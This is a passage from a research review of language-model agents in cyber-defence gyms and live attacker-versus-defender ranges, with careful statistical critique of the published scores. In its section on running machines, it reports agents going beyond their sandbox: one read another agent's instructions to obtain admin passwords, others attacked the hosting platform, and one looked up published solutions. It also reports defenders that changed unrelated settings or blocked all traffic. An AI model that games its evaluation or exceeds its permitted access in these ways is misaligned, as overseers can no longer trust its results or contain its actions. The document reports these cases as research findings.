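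A fault in the PPO training is a more likely cause of the decline than the one they suspect, which is that the reward favours a different policy from the teacher's. The scores they plot are that same reward, and the teacher's policy earned more of it. The learning rate was 0.0016, about five times the 0.0003 used in another CAGE 2 study, and large updates can destroy a good policy. Halving the rate during the transition slowed the decline. The previously trained critic was a poor test of whether wrong critic predictions caused the decline, because it had learned from an unaided agent's games and not the teacher's.

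The 2025 results fit this reading. The guided agent started at about 55 with the older prompt and improved during training, but with the better prompt it started near 70 and got worse. In both cases it finished level with PPO alone, so this training set-up seems to settle at about the same score whether the agent starts above or below it.

The researchers repeated the procedure on nine networks with 4 to 12 hosts, training a new small agent for each. PPO alone overtook the small agent on the seven-host network by about game 700. On the networks with five, six, eight and nine hosts, PPO alone matched the language model by about game 1,250. The method works on other networks, but on most of the smaller ones it leads PPO alone only briefly. The tests don't show whether a small agent can work on a network it has not practised on.

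### A language model that adjusts the reward

A reward bonus leaves every decision to the agent and only changes which choices pay. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to set such bonuses for PPO defenders in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2. The procedure has five steps:

1. Code reads the breakdown of the reward by host and notes any newly compromised machine.
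2. After every tenth batch of training, starting with the twentieth, it selects up to 20 recent cases, with the largest drops in reward first and at most three cases per host.
3. Gemini sees these cases, PPO's responses, and the outcomes of its earlier advice. It recommends an action for each host, such as Analyse, Remove or Restore.
4. Code gives the recommended action a weight of 1, and gives restoring, removing on and analysing the same host weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15.
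5. Whenever PPO responds to a new compromise with an action on the list, its reward for that step rises by 0.01 times the weight.

Martinez and colleagues compared this with PPO alone and with a standard control called potential-based shaping. The control gives each observation o a value Φ(o), which is lower the more serious the visible threat, and changes the reward to

r + λ[γΦ(o′) − Φ(o)]

where o′ is the next observation and λ sets the strength. The agent gains as soon as a threat recedes. Over a game of T steps the middle terms cancel and leave only λ[γᵀΦ(o_T) − Φ(o₀)], so the agent cannot keep collecting points by letting a threat return and removing it again. Gemini's bonuses lack this protection.

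The table gives average scores, with the best of three values of λ for the control:

| Game and attacker | Training steps | Ask the Expert | PPO alone | Shaping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | 75,000 | −59.6 | −80.5 | not stated |
| CAGE 1, B-line | 300,000 | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | 100,000 | −27.9 | −36.8 | −93.8 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | 300,000 | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
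| CAGE 2, B-line | 100,000 | −61.3 | −89.7 | −88.1 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | 300,000 | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | 100,000 | −98.8 | −139.9 | −132.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | 300,000 | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

In three of the four settings, an early lead over PPO of 21 to 41 points shrinks to less than 4, which again suggests faster learning. Against Meander in CAGE 1, the lead grows from 9 points to 18, which could reflect a better final policy. But 300,000 training steps is a short run. In CAGE 2, the best contest entry lost only about 16.6 points per game against Meander over the same 100 steps, so both agents still had a lot to learn there.

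The shaping control did worse than Gemini's bonuses, but it is a weak control. It finished below plain PPO in three of the four settings. It also used the defender's observations, whereas Gemini's bonuses used the reward breakdown, which presumably shows what the attacker actually controls.

A better control would replace Gemini with a rule that always recommends Restore and keep everything else the same. *Ask the Expert* already contains much of this rule. It applies small default bonuses for Restore and Remove from the start, and after each request it applies the full bonus for Restore to any newly compromised host that Gemini has not mentioned.

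The timing also makes it doubtful that Gemini caused the early gains. A batch has 2,048 steps, and the first request to Gemini comes after about 41,000 steps. By step 50,000 against B-line in CAGE 1, the guided agent was 36 points ahead of PPO (−86.7 versus −122.9), but it had received advice only once and trained on it for only about 9,000 steps. A complete run of 300,000 steps includes about 13 requests.

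The bonuses are also small, adding up to at most 1 point in a 100-step game, which is the penalty for a single Restore in CAGE 2. They could hardly affect training unless the code first scaled down the other rewards. It may have done so, since Martinez and colleagues mention normalisation.

### A language model that writes the reward

Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger role in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers gave Claude a description of Cyberwheel and the experts' existing reward file, and asked for changes that would make the defender more "proactive". They found the first answer too generous to decoys and asked for a second version in which decoys still lost some points. PPO then trained defenders on a network of 15 hosts. These are the immediate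 points for each action, leaving out some smaller recurring ones:

| Defender's action | Experts' reward | First Claude version | Second Claude version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20 | −5 |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10 | −10 |

Claude also wrote "stealthy" and "aggressive" versions of the points for the attacker's actions, which form part of the defender's reward. Combining these with the defender's rewards gave nine trained defenders. The researchers measured how many steps passed before the attacker's first impact in 50 games. The next table gives the number of steps that the defender held out in 95 per cent of games:

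| Points for attacker's actions | Experts' reward | First Claude version | Second Claude version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| "Stealthy" | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| "Aggressive" | 10 | 12 | 15 |

In all nine of the paper's cases, the attacker followed the same script, and only the points for its actions changed. The table therefore shows nine ways to train against one opponent, which doesn't support the paper's recommendation to switch between defenders according to the type of attacker. The best combination lasted 18 steps and the experts' combination lasted 15, but each figure depends on the worst two or three games out of 50, so the difference may be due to chance.

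Rewarding the defender for placing decoys led it to place more of them. When the attacker was scored with the experts' points, the first Claude version placed far more decoys than the other two defenders but held out for only 11 steps. The second version mainly reduced the penalty for placing a decoy, which a person could do by editing one number. The researchers did not test that edit. They also could not use reward to compare how quickly the defenders learned, because each version has its own reward scale.

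In *Agentic AI for Cyber Defense*, Jiang, Imani and colleagues (2025) trained a team of hierarchical agents in CAGE 4 on a reward generated by a language model. Rice and colleagues point out that the paper reports results only on this generated reward and gives no CAGE 4 score. Agents can do well on a new reward because it is easier to earn, so the results do not show that the agents learned faster or reached a better final policy, as measured by the benchmark's standard reward. Evaluating the trained agents under that standard reward would provide the CAGE 4 score without any new training.

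### General advice and local knowledge

The language models mostly gave advice that would suit almost any network, such as to investigate a suspicious machine, stop a malicious process early, and restore a machine that the attacker fully controls. This advice helps most in the first few hundred games, when an untrained agent acts almost at random. An agent that trains long enough usually finds the same responses by itself, which would explain why most of the advised agents' leads shrink.

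A fixed rule may be able to supply the same advice as the language model. In Rice and colleagues' CAGE 4 defender, HC-MARL, a filter based on signs of compromise raises the score from about −389 to about −146 without using a language model. Tholl and colleagues' prompts already come close to such a rule, since they define the use of each action and rank the hosts. A short script could replace the teacher by following the same instructions. If its students learned just as fast, the language model would be unnecessary in that game.

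The models had more trouble supplying knowledge of the particular network. Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B often prioritized hosts with "enterprise" in their names over the operational server, despite explicit instructions. Tholl and colleagues replaced the names with numbers, had code count each host's distance from the server, and listed the closest hosts first. In SecurityBot, the PPO agent, rather than the language model, had learned by playing how much the operational hosts were worth. The point loss for a Restore and the attacker's speed are also specific to the game, so an agent must either learn them by playing or be told them.

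The small agent that outperformed PPO, even after PPO had trained for 50,000 games, never learned from the reward. Some of its local knowledge still came from practice in the network, through the people who wrote its teacher's prompt. Tholl and colleagues refined that prompt step by step, judging each version by the reward it earned in the same game.

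## Language models on both sides, on running machines

In a gym such as CAGE 4, an exploit is one entry on a list of actions and takes four steps. On a running machine, an attacker has to find a fault in real software, and a defender that repairs the fault may break the software. Since 2025, researchers have had language models play both roles on such machines, inside isolated test networks. Automatic systems had already played both roles in the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, where they attacked their opponents' programs and patched their own. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the AI Cyber Challenge held by the US defence research agency DARPA, describes that challenge as the successor to the earlier contest.

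### Twenty-three matches between copies of one model

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform for security specialists. In each match, two teams received identical, vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had two agents running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack the opposing team's machine and one to defend its own team's. The defender had full control of its machine from the start, while the attacker knew only its target's network address.

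A match lasted 15 minutes. A team earned 100 points for reading a file that required user access, 200 for one that required root access, and up to 200 for keeping its services running. Twelve matches were draws, and in nine of these neither team captured a file or lost any uptime. In ten of the 11 other matches, both teams had the same number of attack points, so uptime alone decided the winner. A defender that took no action could therefore have done quite well.

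The table shows how many of the 46 teams succeeded under each definition. The last two rows come from adding up the published match results.

| Result | Teams | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17–43% |
| Patched at least one weakness | 25 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
| Patched, and services stayed up | 11 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| Patched, services stayed up, no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% | 8–28% |
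| No intrusion, with or without a patch | 33 | 71.7% | 57–83% |
| Services stayed up, no intrusion, with or without a patch | 18 | 39.1% | 26–54% |

Defenders patched a weakness about twice as often as attackers broke in, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). The difference disappears when defenders must also keep services running. When they must prevent every intrusion as well, attackers lead by 13 percentage points, though that gap could be due to chance.

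Balassone and colleagues see this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers. The evidence is weak because the confidence interval for that last gap runs from 4 points in the defenders' favour to 30 in the attackers', so the data are also consistent with a large advantage for attackers. The two roles' tasks also differed in difficulty. An attacker had to find a way in from outside, while a defender with full control got credit for fixing any one weakness, whether or not the attacker would have used it.

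The patches did not visibly keep attackers out. Attackers broke into 8 of the 25 machines with a patch and 5 of the 21 without one. Patching may still help, since some patches may have come after the break-in, and a weakness that is easy for defenders to find is also easy for attackers. But the 54.3 per cent patching rate is a poor measure of protection. Patched machines also lost uptime more often, 14 of 25 compared with 7 of the 21 others. Defenders often changed settings unrelated to the weakness, such as those for remote login, and people had to redirect them.

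In 18 cases, the defender's machine kept working and no attacker got in, which is what an owner would mostly care about. In 11 of those cases the defender had patched nothing, so the attackers' limits and the 15 minutes they had protected more of these machines than the defenders' work did.

### Other ways to define a successful defence

*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) combines how far the attacker has spread, the harm to important systems, and the disruption the defender causes into one score that covers the whole engagement, not only the final state. A defender therefore scores worse if it stops an attack after an hour instead of a minute, and it is also penalized for shutting everything down. Someone still has to decide how much an hour of downtime matters compared with a stolen password, as CAGE 4's designers did when they set its penalties.

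A defence can succeed even when the exploit works. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads an application's source code before the contest and plans decoys for it. Once a visitor's behaviour confirms that it is an attacker, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. In the experiments, attackers compromised no real targets and every confirmed exploit hit the copy, so counting successful exploits would have made this defence look like a failure.

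### Adding a defender to a cyber range

A cyber range is a network of virtual machines for security exercises. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) measured how much a language-model attacker achieves on such networks with and without a defender. The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini, so they have an interest in that model doing well.

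The defender could change almost anything. It could add firewall rules, stop suspicious processes, change passwords, isolate machines and set up decoys. On the larger ranges it also had a map of the network, administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring system, while the attacker had to discover the network for itself.

The first experiments used two networks in MHBench, an open-source range, and lasted 60 minutes each. The table shows how many flags (files that prove access) the attacker captured.

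| Defence | 6 hosts | 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on a single host | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every host | 0 | 0 |
| One agent with control of every host | 0 | 0 |

The two defending models had almost identical results. An agent on a single host made little difference because the attacker went around it. On the larger network, ten web servers had the same weakness, so protecting one of them left the other nine open to attack.

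Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say in summary that defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0 and 55 per cent. That range excludes the single-host defences, against which the attacker captured 60 to 70 per cent of the flags. The paper also reports a 33 per cent success rate for one of those defenders, although the attacker captured as many flags as it had with no defender, and had missed the other ten then too.

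The zeros need a bigger qualification because the defenders on the 30-host network made every server unreachable by blocking incoming traffic by default on every machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not measure whether ordinary users could still work. A defence like this would fail Balassone and colleagues' uptime test. These results don't show whether the defenders could have kept the attacker out while keeping the servers running.

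### Two larger networks

The researchers then used two ranges from a company that supplies military and government exercises. One represents a corporate network, and the other represents a healthcare provider and a government agency. Each defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

| Network | Defender | Playing time | Hosts fully controlled by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
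| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | about 48 h, over several sessions | 16 |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The 55 per cent in the summary refers to the company network defended by Opus 4.6, where the attacker took 6 hosts instead of 11. The attacker still gained control of the central system that manages all user accounts, so the defence only delayed the loss of the network. The summary also omits the failed defence by alias2-mini, which detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6. However, alias2-mini did not change the important passwords, and four hours in it locked itself out of its own machine.

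On the second network, the attacker took 16 hosts without a defender and none with one, but the playing times were very different. The attacker took only three hosts in its first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes. A zero also doesn't prove that the defender stopped the attacker. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own computer, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker. The network's existing protections, including strong passwords, kept the attacker out. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. This probably contributed to its zero, but one game is not enough to tell how much.

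Attackers have improved a lot since these experiments. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed in every attempt. Defences that held against Opus 4.6 may not hold against these models, though newer models might also defend better. The same model is not necessarily best in both roles. In a test by the network company Cisco, described in Antipov's *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (2026), one model was better at breaking in and others were better at investigating and repairing.

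### Five rounds of attack and repair

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the attacker and defender take turns. The target was a pharmacy management web application with ten known weaknesses. Both agents used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each round, the attacker probed the application and wrote a report giving the location and cause of every fault it had exploited. The defender used the report to edit the source code, restarted the application and checked that it still worked. If a repair failed, the defender could try up to three more times.

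Huang and colleagues count a weakness as closed only if the attack on it fails and the service still works. By that measure, the defender had closed eight of the ten weaknesses after three rounds and nine after five. No repair disrupted the service. A comparison system, in which agents cooperated on repairs without an attacker, disrupted the service in up to 60 per cent of cases and used about 22 per cent more tokens.

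The disruption figure is the most useful result here, because broken services cancelled out most of the defenders' patches in Balassone and colleagues' matches. But RvB's defender had the advantages of readable source code, tests to check its repairs, and no need to hurry, since the attacker did no damage while waiting its turn.

Huang and colleagues attribute the careful repairs to pressure from an opponent. A simpler explanation is that the defender had a report showing where the fault was. Without one, a defender has to search the whole application and may change things that were never broken. Giving the comparison system the same reports, but written by a person or an ordinary scanning tool, would distinguish between the two explanations.

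The evidence that the attacker improved is weaker. Its count of successful exploits rose from five to seven, but this is a running total, which cannot fall. The attacker succeeded with at most seven different exploits, so it may never have managed to use some of the nine closed weaknesses.

### What changes outside a gym

An agent on a running machine can enter any command, so it can find solutions the experimenters did not foresee, including some that ruin the experiment. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one attacker read the defender's instructions on a computer they shared and found administrators' passwords there. Other attackers targeted the platform that hosted the range. In a separate test on Hack The Box, an agent looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 of its 19 flags. The researchers responded by giving the two sides separate machines and adding limits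 to the prompts. None of this could have happened in a gym, where agents choose from a list of actions that includes none of these.

Researchers can again restrict an agent to a fixed list of actions, though this makes it somewhat less flexible. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) let a language model investigate an attack on an emulated network, but carried out the model's decision only if it was in the right format and named an approved action. The defender contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials. Four of the five failures came from replies in the wrong format, a problem that also occurred in the gyms.

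Speed also matters more on a running machine, because the opponent keeps acting while a model decides. A gym waits for each player, so Castro and colleagues' language models lost no points for slowness. Boboila and colleagues found that even the best model they tested would have had to read raw security logs 3.7 times faster to keep up with a live network. Their system therefore uses ordinary code to condense the logs and respond to familiar threats at once, while a language model looks for patterns over a longer period. In Balassone and colleagues' matches, limits on how often the agents could call the model caused delays, which matter a lot in a 15-minute game.

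Observations and actions are also less reliable than in a gym. Boboila and colleagues' defender must check later logs to learn whether a response worked, and an attack step that starts and ends between two readings may leave no trace.

None of the three main studies includes an opponent trained by reinforcement learning, and it would be hard to add one. Trained defenders such as KEEP choose among a simulator's actions and cannot edit a web application. Training would also take too long, since NetSecGame's Q-learning attacker trained on 50,000 games, which at 15 minutes each would take about 17 months without a break. The students who trained an attacker and a defender together avoided part of this problem by having a language model write the commands.

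These contests can therefore compare attackers with defenders, or one language model with another, but not general reasoning with a trained policy. The studies also lack simpler opponents, which would be easy to add. In the MHBench games, the central defender secured every machine within minutes by applying much the same measures to each, and an administrator's ordinary hardening script might have done as well. Without that comparison, the zeros show that preparation works but give little evidence of how well a language model reasons during an attack.

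### Carrying out a task or answering an opponent

In Balassone and colleagues' experiments, attackers and defenders mostly did separate jobs at the same time. A defender looked for weaknesses in its machine and fixed what it found, which it could have done with nobody attacking. The published results do not show how often agents responded to their opponents, such as when a defender noticed an intruder and changed its plan, or an attacker found its route closed and took another.

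Adaptation in RvB is limited. Both agents lose their memory after each round, so neither can learn the other's habits, and only the application changes. The attacker faces whatever faults remain, and the defender repairs the ones in the latest report. Huang and colleagues describe this mathematically as an attacker updating its beliefs about the defender, but an attacker that tries everything on a partly repaired application would produce much the same results.

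The clearest examples of each side responding to the other come from the larger networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. On the company network, Opus 4.6 as defender changed every user's password but left the monitoring system's default logins in place. The attacker got into that system, which had recorded the new passwords, found an administrator's new password and took over the network. On the other network, the defender traced the attack and blocked its source, and the attacker spent the next six hours trying other routes without success.

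Other experiments suggest that attackers often fail to respond in this way. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether they can keep access to a machine after breaking in. Switching on the system's built-in security controls cut GPT-5.6 Sol's successes from 52 to 17 out of 128 tasks. The agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error, so they had no reason to change their approach.

In a follow-up to the 23 matches, also titled *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave some agents regular strategic advice. The advice came from a program that turned the agents' logs into a map of possible attack routes and calculated the best strategy for each side. On one of two easy challenges, teams with an advised defender won 57 per cent of their matches against unadvised teams and lost 29 per cent. Teams with an advised attacker won 33 per cent and lost 43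 per cent. The researchers suspect that advised attackers kept to routes that were no longer open, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. The samples are also small. The results for advised defenders fit 12 wins and 6 losses, a split that would often arise by chance.

Attackers seem to do better when they are told why they failed. In *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026), an attacker and a defender take turns on a Windows server while a third language model acts as judge. When the defender detects an attack, the judge tells the attacker what revealed it, and the attacker replans. This attacker reached its goal in 79 per cent of games, although its success rate fell as the defender received cleaner logs and more information about the attacker's methods. Real defenders don't explain how they detected an intruder, so the 79 per cent partly reflects help a real attacker would not normally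 get.

Researchers could fairly easily measure how much adaptation contributes to a defence by comparing two sets of games. In one set, the defender would work only during its 30-minute head start, and in the other it would continue throughout the attack. If both sets ended the same way, the defender's responses to its opponent would have added nothing to its preparation. Each set would need many games, whereas only single games have been played so far on the larger networks.

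## What a CAGE 4 score measures and how certain the comparisons are

Most of the comparisons so far rest on simulator scores from as few as two games. To examine what a CAGE 4 score consists of and how much chance can change it, Rice and colleagues ran the released versions of KEEP and H-MARL Expert on the same 100 network layouts and recorded what the simulator carried out at each step. Both averages were close to the published scores. KEEP averaged −191.34 over four repeats, against a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, against −129.53.

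### Orders to a busy agent

The CAGE 4 simulator silently discards an order to a busy agent but still charges a point if the order was a Restore. This happens because the reward code counts the Restores that the defenders ordered, not the ones that ran. The simulator's maintainers say that discarding these orders is intended. An agent can avoid the charge if it knows when it is busy, but the list of numbers that the rules describe as its observation leaves this out. The simulator's raw output does include it, and KEEP and H-MARL Expert each have extra code that reads it there. Rice and colleagues switched that code off to see what it was worth:

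| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the busy check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without it | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Restore orders per game with the check | 77 | 37 |
| Restore orders per game without it | 181 | 183 |

H-MARL Expert took the same actions with and without the check, so its 145.98-point loss comes entirely from the penalty for discarded Restores. KEEP's loss also matches the penalty for its discarded Restores, within the variation expected by chance. Without their checks, the two defenders would score less than five points apart.

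Restores incur a penalty whether or not they run. This penalty makes up 41 per cent of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker and 27 per cent of H-MARL Expert's, and accounts for 40 of the 51 points between them in these runs. Most of H-MARL Expert's lead therefore comes from ordering fewer Restores.

An experiment by Rice and colleagues shows that the same defence can get very different scores. They wrote a rule that reads the true state of the network and restores any host the attacker holds. If there is nothing to restore, KEEP acts. The team scored −520 when the rule sent orders at every step and −193 when it waited for agents to be free. In each of the 100 games, the simulator carried out the same actions under both versions, so the network was equally safe.

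The researchers also drew a wrong conclusion because of discarded orders. They had used a slower version of this rule to supervise both defenders against their harsh scripted attacker. It recovered 49 per cent of the extra damage for KEEP and only 14 per cent for H-MARL Expert, so they concluded that H-MARL Expert was harder to direct. When the rule sent orders only when agents were free, the figures were 67 and 59 per cent. H-MARL Expert had seemed harder to direct because its agents were busy more often. Anyone who has a language model send orders to trained agents in CAGE 4 could make the same mistake. Bogdanov and colleagues' results cannot have been affected, because they used CAGE 2, where actions finish in one step.

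### How much of a score is chance

Because KEEP draws its actions at random, two of its games on the same layout can differ. The contest's evaluation script fixes the random numbers for the network but not for the defender, so nobody can reproduce a published score exactly.

To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues had KEEP play the 100 layouts four times. Scores on the same layout had a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while the layouts themselves differed by only 21.03. The share of the variance that comes from KEEP's own draws is therefore

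59.39² ÷ (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

with a 95 per cent interval from 72 to nearly 100 per cent. This share includes the knock-on effects, since the attacker and the users also behave differently once KEEP has made a different choice.

KEEP's score in a single game has a standard deviation of about 63 points, so its average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3. That is precise enough to distinguish KEEP from H-MARL Expert, but not to distinguish the top two entries in the CAGE 4 contest, which finished 4.65 points apart. If those entries' scores vary as much as KEEP's, distinguishing them would take about 1,400 games each.

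How the defender chooses actions from its probabilities affects the score even more. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −552 when it always took its most probable action. Researchers often publish comparisons without stating which method they used. Shaikh and colleagues, for example, don't state it for the H-MARL defender in their October study. All six of their attackers faced the same defender, so the choice of method should affect the attackers' ranking less than their absolute success rates.

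Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times, each time to the point where improvement stops according to a comment in its code. The three versions scored −317, −219 and −190. The 127-point range is more than twice the gap between the two released defenders, and only one of the three versions matched the released KEEP. A comparison with a single trained agent therefore depends partly on how lucky its training run was. Prompted models don't have this problem because everyone starts from the same weights, but the choice of prompt can introduce as much variation.

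The busy check also affects learning. In four pairs of training runs, KEEP learned faster without the check for the first hundred updates, but the version trained with the check was ahead in every pair from the second hundred on. After four hundred updates, that version led by an average of 250 points, even when both versions had the check during testing. Researchers who train an agent on the documented observation may therefore get a weaker agent as well as a lower score.

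### The gap between KEEP and the language models

Castro and colleagues ran only two games per condition, but the gap of 2,054 points between their GPT-4o-mini and KEEP teams is too large to be due to chance. If each team's average covers ten games, two against each of five attackers, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about 1,700 to 2,400 points.

The Restore charge probably can't produce the gap alone either. This is an inference, because Castro and colleagues published no Restore count for the GPT-4o-mini team. Five agents can send 2,500 orders in a 500-step game, and at least 2,054 of them (82 per cent) would have to be Restores to produce the gap. That is unlikely with a prompt that discouraged Restore. Even H-MARL Expert ordered only 183 Restores when it ran without its busy check and sent an order at almost every step.

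Harder attackers may explain part of the difference between their KEEP's −493 and the released version's −191. Short training may also contribute, since Rice and colleagues' own retrained KEEP averaged −458 after 400 updates and was still improving. The lack of a working busy check, if the retrained version had none, could account for about another hundred points. None of these explanations favors the language models, because a better KEEP would have widened its lead over them.

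Castro and colleagues' smaller comparisons are much less certain. When two defenders play two games each and their scores vary as much as KEEP's, their averages can differ by about 120 points by chance alone. The score gaps between o3-mini, o1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 in the mixed team must be larger than that to support ranking them.

The trial used to select the prompt provides even weaker evidence. If its teams' scores varied even half as much as a sleeping team's, two equally good prompts could easily score 1,300 points apart. The largest gap between prompts for any one model was 922, so the choice of prompt may have been more or less random.

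More games would have fixed this. At 78 minutes per run, playing a hundred games one after another with the GPT-4o-mini team would take three to five days, depending on whether a run means two games or one. Several computers running in parallel could finish in a day.

### Error margins for success rates

Shaikh and colleagues compared success rates instead of scores. The 95 per cent margin for a success rate p over n games is roughly

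± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which for their 200 games per attacker is never more than seven percentage points. The table applies the same method to differences between attackers in the October study:

| Network | Success rates compared | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | Best trained attacker 78.5%, Foundation-Sec 18.0% | 60.5 | 53 to 68 |
| 100 hosts | Best trained attacker 81.0%, Foundation-Sec 50.5% | 30.5 | 22 to 39 |
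| 100 hosts | Weakest trained attacker 51.0%, Foundation-Sec 50.5% | 0.5 | −9 to 10 |
| 1,010 hosts | Foundation-Sec 55.0%, every trained attacker 0% | 55.0 | 48 to 62 |

The 60-point lead in CAGE 4 is reliable, but the half-point lead on the 100-host network comes from a single game (102 wins against 101) and isn't evidence of a real difference.

These margins account for chance variation between games but not between training runs. The three trained attackers give a rough estimate of the training variation if treated as repeats of one design. Their average on the 100-host network is 65 per cent, but with only three widely differing results, the 95 per cent interval runs from 27 per cent to the maximum. Foundation-Sec's 50.5 per cent lies well inside that interval, so although the best trained attacker beat Foundation-Sec, a newly trained one might not. In CAGE 4 the same calculation gives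 an interval of 60 to 86 per cent, far above Foundation-Sec's 18 per cent.

In the May study by Shaikh and colleagues, PPO alone won none of its 200 games. Its true win rate could be as high as 1.8 per cent, which is still clearly worse than QwQ-32B's 30 per cent. The difference between Foundation-Sec at 6.5 per cent and DeepHat at 4 per cent is well within the margin of error.

### Percentages of a small loss

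Researchers often report a change in score as a percentage. A good defender in the CAGE games has a small loss, so even a small change in its score can be a large percentage.

In *Trident*, H-MARL Expert lost 133 points to the standard script and 717 more than that to the trained planner, an increase of 539 per cent. The other H-MARL defender lost 941 points to the script and 1,301 more than that to the planner, an increase of 138 per cent. The percentage increase is about four times as large for H-MARL Expert, although it lost fewer extra points, because it had lost so little to the script. *Trident*'s headline figure of 628 per cent averages four such percentages, so it gives the most weight to the defenders that lost the fewest points to the standard script.

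The 1,982 per cent fall that King and colleagues report for the winning CAGE 2 defender needs the same caution. If that defender started near its contest score of −3.5 against B-line, its score fell by about 69 points. This is a serious failure, but a defender that does nothing loses about 219 points in 30 steps.

The same arithmetic makes prompted models look worse in CAGE 2. Gemini 3 Flash's loss with three agents was more than four times the best trained defender's, but the difference is only 12.6 points, or 6 per cent of the gap between the trained defender's score and the score for doing nothing. The ratio is also unstable, since it would fall to 3.6 if the trained defender lost one more point and rise to 6.5 if it lost one point less. The ratio still matters to someone who expects many such attacks, but the difference in points and the score for doing nothing should appear next to it.

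### Reward and the true state of the network

A more precise score would not necessarily be a better measure of security. Bates and colleagues point out that gyms calculate the reward at the end of each step. If the attacker takes over a host and the defender cleans it within the same step, the reward shows no break-in. Their "ground truth score" for step t is

max(hosts compromised during the step, hosts compromised at its end)

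so if three hosts are compromised midway and two at the end, the step counts as three.

They then trained PPO defenders in a repaired version of CAGE 2. They did 25 training runs for each reward and tested each trained policy in 1,000 games. One group trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward. Another earned one point for every step in which no host was compromised and the attacker was still in the user subnet, and nothing otherwise. The attacker was B-line, and games lasted 100 steps.

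| | Trained on standard reward | Trained on simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean standard score per step | −0.99 | −1.37 |
| Median standard score per step | −1.09 | −0.97 |
| Compromised hosts per step (ground truth) | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Root access gained on user hosts, per game | 4.2 | 20.6 |
| Root access gained on enterprise hosts, per game | 21.8 | 1.3 |
| Root access gained on the operational server, per game | 8.1 | 0.3 |
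| Impacts on the operational server, per game | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Restores per game | 86 | 66 |

Defenders trained on the standard reward have a better mean standard score than those trained on the simple reward, but they also have more compromised hosts. Defenders trained on the simple reward learned to hold the attacker among the user machines, while those trained on the standard reward learned to let it reach the enterprise hosts and clean those hosts repeatedly, with 57 Restores per game there. Bates and colleagues suggest that this second strategy may protect the server by keeping the attacker stuck nearby, but they consider it untenable for defending a real network.

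Neither group is more secure on every measure. The defenders trained on the simple reward let through about nine times as many impacts on the operational server as those trained on the standard reward, although such impacts were rare in both groups. Their worst policies were also worse, with 3.1 compromised hosts per step in the bottom 5 per cent, against 2.0 for the standard reward. The ground truth score is also biased, because it counts a user's machine the same as the operational server. It measures nearly the same thing that the simple reward rewards, so it is not very surprising that defenders trained on that reward do better on it.

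Bates and colleagues also varied who moves first in Yawning Titan, a simpler gym. With a detailed reward like those in most gyms, defenders had 5.7 compromised hosts per step when the attacker always moved first and 13.2 when the order was random. Real attackers don't take turns, so a trained policy's score may depend on a fixed turn order that exists only in the simulator. Nobody seems to have run this test on a language model.

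If Castro and colleagues' language models avoided Restore, they would probably still score poorly on a count of compromised hosts instead of reward. By contrast, 46 per cent of KEEP's Restores were on compromised hosts, although only 19 per cent of the hosts it could restore were compromised.

### Which language models have played

The table lists the language models that chose actions or wrote attack programs in the main gym experiments. Its last column gives the release date of the newest general-purpose model in each experiment.

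| Study | Gym | Language models | Newest release |
|---|---|---|---|
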